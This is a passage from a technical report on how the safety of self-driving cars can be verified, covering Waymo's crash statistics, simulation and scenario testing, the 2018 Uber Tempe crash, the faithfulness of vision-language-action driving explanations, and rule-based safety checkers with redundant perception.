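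Errors in the human benchmark can matter more than chance. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is outside the interval in the table. Waymo doesn't correct the rate for serious injuries, but it relies on police reports to identify them and marks a case as unknown if the report doesn't arrive in time. Waymo has only about three serious-injury crashes, so adding two from late reports could lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

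The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. According to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure. For crashes overall, it found 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where inconsistent rules about which crashes are reportable may have affected the result.

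Few other companies' records allow such a check because, as IIHS points out, the United States has no national requirement to report miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types across every company that files crash reports. It finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of these companies' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, which fits Waymo's results. But the mix doesn't show the crash rate, so a company with an ordinary mix could still have far too many crashes.

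Deaths are still so rare that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison, so it doesn't report them separately. Its total mileage is almost exactly the 272 million miles calculated above, but that distance is enough only if there were no deaths. The national rate also isn't a like-for-like benchmark, because it includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles. It divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, although an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. The national figures for 2022 show 1.9 crashes of all kinds per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the second figure is the right comparison for a single company's fleet.

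Waymo's record also excludes motorways, because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and covers little driving in snow, because its cities get little of it. The benchmark makes no adjustment for the time of day. The miles come from many software versions, so they reflect the company's record over several years better than the performance of the version now on the road.

Regulation 185 also uses a different standard, a competent and careful driver, whereas Waymo's benchmark includes people who were drunk or texting. Nobody records how many miles attentive, sober people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. The nearest substitute is an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent car models. Newer cars have better safety equipment, but their drivers aren't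 necessarily more careful.

These statistics can be calculated without knowing what software is inside the car, so a company with an opaque network could produce the same table and draw the same conclusions. But Waymo could collect these miles only by running a driverless service, so a developer that has to show safety before launch needs other evidence.

### Scenarios, tracks and simulators

Testers can create a dangerous scene instead of waiting for it to occur. They describe the child behind the van by a few quantities, such as the car's speed, the gap between the van and the lane, the child's speed and the moment she steps out. They vary these quantities and record how often the car hits her. The scene's contribution to the crash rate is the number of times it occurs per mile multiplied by the share of occurrences that end in a collision.

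If a child steps out like this once every 100,000 miles and the car hits one in 10,000 of them, that is one collision per billion miles. To show that the car hits no more than one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a collision, by the same rule of three as before. That is too many to stage with a dummy on a test track, but a simulator can run that many variations. Testers can reduce the number of runs by simulating the most dangerous versions more often than they occur in reality and giving each result a proportionally smaller weight. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have already used such methods on end-to-end systems.

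The calculated rate leaves out any scene that nobody thought to list, however often it happens on the road. The figure of once every 100,000 miles has to come from road data, so scenario testing reduces the need for mileage but doesn't remove it.

Scenario tests are good at exposing poor systems. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers also found previously unknown dangerous situations. A system with that crash rate has only a 5% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash, so testers need very little driving to reject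 it. Autoware's default software has a readable, modular structure, but that did not make it safe.

Simulation can also provide some evidence about fatal crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the car doesn't repeat fatal human mistakes, but the method can't reveal mistakes that only a neural network would make, because those aren't in the records of human crashes.

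Simulated tests count as evidence only if the simulator reproduces real driving accurately enough. Testers can check this by comparing track runs with simulated ones, using measures such as the speed at impact and the point at which the car starts to brake. They need many runs of each because results vary from run to run. If the two sets of results differ by more than this ordinary variation, the simulator needs work. If they agree, that supports using the simulator only for conditions similar to those tested. A simulator that reproduces braking on dry asphalt in daylight may be inaccurate for a wet road at night.

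The simulated people and cars also have to behave realistically. If simulated drivers always leave a generous gap, a car that merges badly will look safe. The rules for judging this evidence are still developing. In October 2026 the European Commission listed generating evidence for the safety case among the matters in Regulation 185 that need further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Object lists and simulated cameras

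A simulator for testing the planner in a modular system can be simple. It sends the planner a list of objects, receives a trajectory, moves the car and sends the next list, without having to render any images.

To test an end-to-end system, the simulator has to generate the images every camera would record several times a second, including shadows, reflections and the van's dirty windows, plus lidar and radar data if the car uses them. Mistakes in the images can make the car perform better or worse than it would on a real street. If the simulator doesn't draw the child's feet under the van, the network loses a clue, and the car does worse. If the simulator draws the child with unnaturally sharp edges, the network may detect her too easily. Testers often can't tell which details matter, because they don't know what the network uses.

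One way to look for errors in a simulator is to give the driving network a real image and a simulated copy of the same scene, then compare the trajectories it produces. If they differ, the simulator has left out or added something that affects the driving. If they match, this is evidence only about that network and that scene, and a retrained version may respond to different details.

Perception in a modular system also depends on images, so its developer still faces part of the problem. But engineers can test a detector on real recordings, because whether it finds the child in a given image doesn't depend on what the car does next. They can then add realistic errors to the planner's object lists, such as a box that appears half a second late or vanishes for a few frames.

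### Replay and closed-loop tests

In a replay test, also called an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the software and compare its output with what the human driver did. The software's decisions have no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the car carries out each decision, and the next image shows the result.

The difference matters most when small errors add up. Suppose a network points the car 1 degree too far to the right at 30 mph (48 km/h). In replay, every image was recorded from the human driver's position, so the error stays at 1 degree and looks minor. In a closed-loop test, the car drifts sideways by about 23 centimetres a second. After three seconds it is 70 centimetres off course, and the camera is in a position that may never have occurred in training. Replay also hides the imitation problem described earlier, in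 which a network continues whatever the car was already doing.

In the recent steering study by Ghalan and colleagues, described earlier, the clear-weather network was tested on images recorded along the arterial road. Its average steering change stayed well within the limit in full-strength fog and low sun, yet the car left its lane when the network drove it in those conditions. Two cases on one simulated road can't establish how often replay results are misleading, but they show that a network can pass a replay test comfortably and still fail when it drives the car.

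Replay also can't show how other road users would respond to the software. If the software brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind doesn't react and may drive straight through the software's car. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty in judging a safety monitor from road data. If the monitor intervenes and nothing bad happens, analysts can't tell from the log whether the intervention was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how others might have responded, and the result depends on their model.

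Replay is a sound way to answer some questions. If the software predicts that a cyclist will turn left, engineers can check what the cyclist did a few seconds later, provided that the car's own behaviour didn't influence the cyclist's choice. A developer can check millions of forecasts this way at little cost, but only if the software produces readable forecasts and not just a path.

### How much detail a log needs

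Test results and road data also vary in how much detail they include about each failure. Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when a log omits the type of failure. In their example, a monitor either allows a proposed trajectory or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous trajectory, and some logs record only that it failed.

They used conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that evidence supports, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the data. In the example, the assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and needs to be 95% sure that it meets a chosen limit.

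The missing detail makes no difference until there is a failure, but after one failure it can make an enormous difference. If the failure follows about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows its type may need about 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who doesn't know the type would calculate that roughly a thousandth as many are needed. With slightly weaker prior evidence, the assessor who knows the type can never regain 95% confidence.

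The vaguer log gives the more favourable answer because it omits the type of failure. If a log records that the monitor allowed something dangerous, a sceptic can argue that a good monitor would almost never make that error, so this one is probably not good. Without the type, the failure might have been a needless intervention, and the sceptic's argument is much weaker. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result.

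The numbers are worst cases for an illustrative target, and the study doesn't convert them into miles or injuries. The calculation also assumes that one decision's outcome doesn't affect the next, which is only roughly true of a car that makes several decisions a second on the same street. If the assessor allows for some doubt about this assumption, the worst-case confidence rises at first as failure-free data accumulates, but then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may mean only that the conditions stayed easy.

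Developers of end-to-end systems can record some of this detail without examining the network's internals. An analyst can tell from the car's behavior whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake for a child, but not whether the network had detected the child.

### Where internal structure saves testing

Testers don't need to know anything about a driving system's architecture to reject it if it is bad, measure its injury rate over enough miles, or estimate how often it fails in a listed scene. The architecture does affect how many of those tests have to involve the whole car.

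In the van case, a modular developer can measure on real recordings how long the detector takes to register a half-hidden child. The developer can then run the 30,000 variations with object lists and the measured delays, and reserve the expensive runs, with simulated cameras or a real car, for checking that the parts work together. If a run fails, engineers can use the readable log to design the next tests around the faulty part. A network that outputs only a path needs realistic images for all 30,000 runs.

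The saving holds only if the delays in the object lists resemble those that occur on the road. Detection errors tend to cluster, since low sun that hides the child in one frame will probably hide her in the next ten. If a developer adds random errors to each frame independently, the planner will perform well, but in a situation that rarely occurs on the road.

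## Does dividing the system into modules make it easier to verify?

Dividing a driving system into modules lets engineers split one safety requirement into several smaller ones. Suppose a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared is travelling at 30 km/h when a child appears 12 metres ahead. It needs about 5 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on. It covers the other 7 metres in 0.84 seconds, so the brakes must be fully on by then. The engineers could allow 0.4 seconds for perception, 0.1 each for prediction and planning, and 0.2 for the brakes to respond, leaving 0.04 in reserve.

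Each team can then test its own part against its own limit. A carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier can write the 0.4-second limit into the contract. If a test car hits the dummy and the log shows that the bounding box took 0.7 seconds to appear, the carmaker knows which supplier has to fix the problem. If the car runs a network that outputs only a path, the carmaker can tell from the log that the car braked too late, but not why.

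Verifying modules separately works only if the limits set for them cover what matters and the modules behave the same way when combined. A fatal crash in 2018 shows that readable interfaces between modules can help a great deal after an accident but may do little to prevent one.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Its human operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman and what path it had predicted for her.

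| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
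| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the prediction software discarded the object's past positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

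The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. By then the car could not avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. The car sounded an alert, began to plan a gradual slowdown and hit her at 39 mph.

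The investigators could trace the failure to particular design decisions, and Uber could change them. Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changes, and allowed it to brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that the revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate for a crash it had already studied, but the recorded speeds suggest that even a late correction would have helped. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within its braking limits.

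The modular structure had not exposed the flaw in time, although Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The system reported no faults during the trip. Perception detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it had found an object there. The prediction software worked as designed. The danger came from combining unstable labels with a rule that erased the object's history whenever its label changed. To find this problem, testers would have had to feed the prediction software a realistic sequence of changing labels.

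The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Each system could brake the car by itself, but the two companies said that the radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module had no way to choose between commands from two systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

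### What a perception score leaves out

The perception module in a modern modular system is usually a neural network too, so the mismatch with ISO 26262 fully applies to it. Developers have to measure the detector statistically, and the usual scores are hard to convert into a risk of collision. Suppose a detector processes ten camera frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. One missed frame hardly matters, but ten in a row mean the car doesn't detect the pedestrian for a second. The probability of ten misses in a row is 10⁻²⁰ if misses are independent, but close to 1% if a miss always persists.

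Most detectors will be somewhere in between. If *q* is the chance that a miss is followed by another miss, the probability that ten given consecutive frames are all misses is 0.01 × *q*⁹.

| Chance that a miss is followed by another | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 258 |
| 99% | 1 in 109 |

All four detectors find the pedestrian in 99% of frames, so a carmaker that specifies only this percentage in the contract could receive any of them. A better contract would limit how long a pedestrian within braking distance can go unreported. But a supplier can test that limit only on continuous recordings that include the conditions in which misses persist, such as low sun, and those conditions may be rare in its data. In Tempe, Uber's system mislabelled the pedestrian for the entire 5.6 seconds, yet this error would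 hardly have changed an accuracy figure averaged over thousands of other pedestrians.

How much an error matters also depends on the software that uses the output. When Uber's system labeled a woman with a bicycle a "bicycle", the mistake was dangerous because the prediction software relied on the label. It would have been minor if that software had relied on her measured movement. A supplier therefore can't say how safe its detector is without knowing how the rest of the system uses its output, and a new planner can make old evidence about the detector less relevant.

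A carmaker can reduce this dependence by setting limits strict enough for any reasonable planner. The supplier then has to meet some requirements that this car doesn't need, and perhaps some that no current network can meet.

### What joint training offers instead

Joint training takes account of which errors matter by correcting perception according to its effect on the path. A separately trained detector may receive the same penalty for missing a distant pedestrian on the far pavement as for missing the child behind the van. In joint training, missing the distant pedestrian leads to little or no correction if it doesn't affect the path.

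Supporters of end-to-end driving also argue that fixed interfaces discard useful information, as with the feet visible under the van, but passing more detail to the planner doesn't always improve the driving. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) calls it a misconception that a high-resolution internal picture of the surroundings leads to better planning, though it does improve perception scores. The study found that all-round perception worked when the network otherwise limited how much information the picture could carry. One possible reason is that a planner given less detail has fewer chances to learn from irrelevant features. A narrow interface may therefore improve the driving as well as make the system easier to inspect.

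Readable intermediate outputs, such as object boxes and forecasts, restore some visibility, but they help explain a manoeuvre only if the network used them. Some designs don't use them on the road at all. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes how PARA-Drive trains perception, prediction and planning modules side by side but runs only the planning module when it drives, which makes it faster. The readable outputs help in training, but a crash log would contain none of them unless the developer had chosen to run the other modules too.

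### Do readable outputs affect the path?

Removing one object from the network's internal data directly tests whether the planned path depends on that object. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with SparseDrive, a published end-to-end network that detects objects and then plans a path. They tested 4,016 detected objects in 81 frames of recorded driving. In a separate calculation, they used each object's position, speed and type to estimate whether it could physically affect the car.

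On average, removing a relevant object moved the path 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. This is fairly reassuring, since it means the path depends mostly on the relevant objects. But in a typical frame, removing the most influential irrelevant object moved the path about as much as removing an average relevant one. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it sets the highest of dozens of values against an average. It still means a car could slow down for a roadside object that poses no danger.

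Guo and colleagues also removed the suspicious objects and let the network plan again. The average distance from the human driver's path rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They conclude that this common measure is a poor indicator of whether a network relies on the right objects. Because the study used a small sample and replayed recordings, it does not establish whether removing those objects would make the car safer.

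An inspector should be careful with the reassuring result, too. The experiment deleted the network's whole internal record of an object, which holds more than the readable box decoded from it. The path clearly depends on the record, but it may depend on parts that the box doesn't show. The relevance calculation also uses the network's own detections, so it can't reveal a child the network missed entirely.

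### Do written explanations affect the path?

Vision-language-action models take in camera images, write a short text about the scene and output a path. Such a model might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian, which an investigator can read more easily than a list of bounding boxes. However, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

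Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four of these models by editing each model's text before it produced a path. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless characters or changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". To control for wording, they subtracted the change in path caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. The table shows the remaining change as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. Its last column covers the models' unedited texts.

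| Model | Deleting the text | Largest effect of changing its meaning | Stated left or right matched the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, two data sets | 19% and 26% | 8% and 10% | 187 of 202 and 66 of 74 scenes |
| ORION | 7% | 4% | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, yet changing the meaning of the text has little effect on the path. The text can therefore describe the manoeuvre fairly accurately without being the reason for it. Both the text and the path may follow from the navigation instruction the model receives. An investigator who checked only whether the explanation fitted the manoeuvre would trust the explanation too much.

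Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to a change in meaning, but the direction given in its own text matches the path no more often than chance. This may be partly because the researchers judged the path's direction by the side on which it ended, so a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left would count as a mismatch.

Blanking the cameras is also a harsh comparison, since the images contain most of what a driver needs. It is probably safer that a false sentence can't easily override the images. But if the images can outweigh the text, the text is weak evidence of why the car moved as it did.

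The same researchers used image-editing software to erase objects that the models had given as reasons for a manoeuvre. The new explanations no longer mentioned the erased objects, which suggests that the text responds to the scene. But the new path didn't always follow the manoeuvre described in the new text.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models' accuracy on questions about cause and effect in a street scene with their error in predicting a path. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The correlation between question accuracy and path error was only −0.1, but with 13 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. Because the correlation is across models, it doesn't show whether one model's reasoning affects its own path.

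Chembu and colleagues tested that second point in only one scene. When they replaced the reasoning with contradictory instructions, Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. Manalu and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran editing experiments on this model using 349 driving events and found a modest effect.

Training may strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and the path it chooses. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples. One version had received further training to improve its paths. The paths often improved even where an annotator found the reasoning no better, or worse. The team then trained a model with a consistency reward, which favored descriptions that matched the images, reasoning steps that followed from one another, and paths that matched the stated decision.

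Its score for faithful reasoning was 18% higher than that of a model trained only to reduce path error, and 4% higher than that of one trained with an existing method for matching text to action. It also responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to unusual scenes that the team created by editing images. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A model can produce an explanation in which every step is consistent, yet compute the path in a different way. A developer who wants to use explanations in a safety case would therefore need results from editing experiments as well as a log of plausible explanations.

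### Modular and end-to-end systems on the same tests

If dividing a system into modules made it safer as well as easier to inspect, the difference might appear when modular and end-to-end systems drive through the same situations. Two linked studies tested eight open driving systems with the same method. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) covers four modular ones: Apollo, Autoware and the systems built into the Carla and LGSVL simulators. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) then covers InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive.

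The method puts the car in a difficult position at a merge, a lane change or a junction, but only where calculation shows that a safe response exists, so any collision is the software's fault. The modular systems had accidents, software failures and blockages, and broke traffic rules. All four end-to-end systems also had safety problems, including accidents, traffic violations, unintended changes of route and driving off the road.

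The studies can't show which architecture is safer. The end-to-end systems are research models with top speeds between 14 and 23 km/h, and Li and colleagues warn that low speeds can hide flaws. InterFuser is a hybrid, because a separate module adjusts the car's speed according to nearby vehicles and obstacles. The method looks for failures in deliberately critical situations, so it doesn't estimate how often each system would crash in ordinary traffic.

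Public rankings are an even weaker basis for comparison. The Carla Leaderboard, a common simulator test, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each incident. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores higher (100 × 0.5 = 50) than one that stops safely after 40% of the route (40). The ranking also doesn't distinguish avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

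The two studies do offer some evidence about which kind of system is easier to assure. To build fair tests, the researchers had to know how quickly each car could brake and accelerate. Most modular systems define this explicitly, so the researchers could calculate it. For the end-to-end systems, they had to measure it by driving each one towards obstacles and along clear roads.

The method also needs fewer tests because it assumes that a system which passes the hardest version of a situation will pass the easier ones. This assumption didn't always hold for InterFuser. In one merging test, it was safe in all five runs with a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead, but a collision occurred in one of five runs with the vehicle 240 metres ahead, which should have been easier. In another test, five runs from the same starting position produced safe waiting, safe merging and collisions.

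Some of this variation comes from the simulator, which can produce slightly different sensor data for the same scene, and five runs are too few to tell a systematic weakness from a rare failure. Testers of a hand-written planner can read its rule for when to merge and check whether more space ahead could ever make it behave worse, but testers of a learned driver have to run the easier cases too.

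## Can a rule-based checker make a learned driver certifiable?

In a hybrid system, the developer can base much of the safety argument on a separate checker, whose rules engineers can read, instead of on the opaque learned driver. This works fairly well for planning mistakes, because a short piece of ordinary code can test whether a path keeps a safe distance. It works less well for perception mistakes, because the checker needs to know where other road users are, and that information usually comes from neural networks too.

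As the car approaches the child behind the van, the learned driver proposes a path for the next few seconds. The checker compares this path with a list of nearby objects and applies rules about safe distances, the edges of the road and how hard the car can brake or turn. If the path passes, the controller follows it. If it leads too close to the child, the checker rejects it and a fallback takes over. The fallback may brake in the lane, or it may be a second driving system with its own path. This cycle repeats several times a second.

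The checker can be much simpler than the driver because it doesn't have to choose a lane, negotiate a merge or give passengers a smooth ride. Engineers can write a requirement for each rule, trace it to a few lines of code and run every branch in tests. ISO 26262 calls for this kind of evidence, which engineers can't produce for a neural network.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) and many other recent designs build on this arrangement, and the Simplex architecture is an older forerunner. *Savvy* (2024) describes Simplex as a complex high-performance system and a simpler high-assurance one running in parallel. The complex system controls the machine until it threatens to violate safety, and then decision logic hands control to the simpler one. That logic is hard to build because safety and performance conflict. Intervening early interrupts many harmless manoeuvres, but waiting may leave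 the simpler system with no safe manoeuvre available.

### Splitting a strict requirement

ISO 26262 gives developers a reason to build cars this way because it lets them divide a safety requirement between redundant parts, a step called decomposition. If "brake for a pedestrian in the car's path" is an ASIL D requirement, two parts developed to ASIL B can sometimes meet it together. The standard also allows an uneven split, in which one part keeps ASIL D and the other needs only ordinary quality management. A developer could assign ASIL D to the checker and its fallback, and only quality management to the learned driver. The learned driver would then not need a complete specification or readable units, which it lacks.

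*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains that the split has two conditions. The parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must comply with the original requirement by itself. A checker that only limits how sharply the car can steer would fail the second condition, because it does nothing about pedestrians.

One paper describes the safety method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, an approved Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified version of the design, a "comfort channel" normally drives the car. Three safety channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar, separately track objects and check that the car keeps a safe distance. If at least two of them request emergency braking, an arbiter overrides the comfort channel. The comfort channel therefore has no safety-critical role, which is what the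 developer of a learned driver would want.

But the three safety channels use neural networks to track objects, and each channel will occasionally miss an object, so none complies with the requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues therefore conclude that decomposition can't lower the integrity level of any channel. In their example, all three channels have to meet the original ASIL B, even though the vote stops a single channel's error from reaching the brakes. They suggest that a revised standard could settle how to apply the two conditions to parts with performance limits.

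Decomposition can therefore reduce the verification demands on the learned driver by shifting them to the perception the checker relies on. The voting code is easy to assure by the usual methods, including full line and branch coverage, but the networks that provide its inputs have all the specification and coverage problems described earlier.

### A safe distance and a wrong measurement

The best-known set of rules for a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built it from five common-sense rules:

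- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if that is possible without causing another.

To turn the first rule into mathematics, they assume the worst that each car might reasonably do. The car ahead brakes hard. The car behind speeds up until it responds, and then brakes fairly gently. The smallest safe gap is

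*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *ρa*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- *d*, the distance from the front of the car behind to the rear of the car ahead
- *v*₁, the speed of the car behind, which is the one using the checker
- *v*₂, the speed of the car ahead
- *ρ*, the response time
- *a*, the most that the car behind may accelerate during the response time
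- *b*, the least that it will brake afterwards
- *B*, the most that the car ahead is assumed to brake

The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the car ahead covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The four terms are 10, 0.4, 57.8 and 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. If the gap falls below this, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars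 travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

The proof assumes that the measured gap is correct. If the true gap is 36 metres but the sensors report 45, the checker passes the path because 45 exceeds the required 43. The car is then 7 metres too close, even though the code and the mathematics are correct. In the formula's worst case, it would hit the stationary car ahead at about 27 km/h.

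That outcome is far from certain, because the car could still stop in time by braking at 4.6 m/s² instead of 4, which most cars can easily do on a dry road. But the proof no longer rules out a crash. A developer can guard against such errors by adding a margin, as BMW's distance checks do for perception errors. To cover sensors that overestimate distances by a quarter, as in this example, the checker would have to require a reading of at least 54 metres. But no margin helps if the sensors miss the car ahead altogether.

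### When two channels miss the same thing

Developers mainly answer this objection with redundancy. Suppose two perception channels each have a 10⁻⁴ chance of missing a danger in any hour, and a crash can happen only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million hours.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels at once. These shared failures occur at a rate of 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. Independent failures add only about 10⁻⁸, so the pair fails about once in 200,000 hours, 500 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. It would meet the EU's example criterion of one death in ten million hours only if no more than one joint failure in 50 were fatal.

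If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable but 5% of each channel's failures are still shared, joint failures become only ten times rarer, not the hundred times rarer expected if the channels failed independently.

Mobileye splits its perception into a camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem, and says that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's chance of missing it, which assumes that the failures are independent. The original RSS paper makes a weaker assumption, that the joint probability is at most *c* times the product, where *c* measures how far the subsystems depend on each other. In the example above, *c* is about 500.

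Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect *c* to be small because sensors tend to fail in different ways. In bad weather, a camera may miss an object, while reflections from particles in the air may make lidar report an object that isn't there. They therefore argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could support a target of one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. But if two channels each failed once in 100,000 hours and shared 5% of their failures, they would fail together once in two million hours, 500 times more often than the target. Joint failures would still be so rare that 100,000 hours of recordings could hardly show whether *c* was small.

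Werling and colleagues at BMW found reasons to expect some overlap between failures. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens its stopping distance. The engineers therefore model these links separately for each dangerous scenario, train the sensor channels on separate data sets and restage rare situations on a test track.

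One example shows how redundancy can reduce testing. Three sensors each meet 1,000 representative pedestrians. The first misses none, the second misses one and the third misses two. After an allowance for the small sample, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000, if their failures are independent. Engineers would need roughly 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate by testing only the complete car. The figures are illustrative, and the reduction shrinks as the sensors' failures become more closely linked.

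Shared failures are also an argument against feeding every sensor into one network. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, gives a mathematical example with three sensors that are each wrong with a small probability *ε*. Two are easy to learn from and the third is hard. Training a network for each sensor and taking a majority vote reduces the error to the order of *ε*². The error of a single network trained on all three stays at *ε* for a very long time, because the network relies on the easy sensors and is slow to learn from the hard one. The example shows that this problem can occur, but it is synthetic and supports the approach Mobileye sells, so it is not evidence of how often the problem occurs.

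The design in *Connected Dependability Cage* goes further by running several different AI perception models side by side and adding a fallback path that uses no AI. The fallback fits Salay and Czarnecki's earlier suggestion that engineers could program obstacle detection conventionally. It could keep working when a scene unlike anything in the training data causes every model to fail, but fog or a parked van can still hide an obstacle from both the models and the fallback.

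### What companies have documented

Agarwal describes General Motors' "compound AI" as a learned driver with readable perception outputs and guardrails that test each trajectory against physics, the drivable space and safety margins. The guardrails can use the same decoded tracks and maps as the trajectory generator, and those outputs come from a shared encoder, the part of the network that first processes the sensor data. Agarwal mentions no separate perception for the guardrails, so if the encoder misses a child behind a van, the driver and the guardrails could both miss the child. Training can also use these outputs to penalise trajectories that collide with something or leave the road, so a gap in perception could also affect what the driver learns.

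Mobileye's design keeps the sensor channels apart. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (December 2020), Mobileye announced that it was developing two completely separate self-driving systems. Its later documents add a way to combine systems when a vote isn't possible. Three sensors can vote on whether to brake, but as Mobileye points out, three systems might suggest turning left, turning right and going straight, which leaves no majority.

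Mobileye's answer has three parts. A "primary" system proposes a path or a lane position, a "guardian" judges whether it is valid, and a "fallback" supplies an alternative if the guardian rejects it. A wrong result then needs two failures:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
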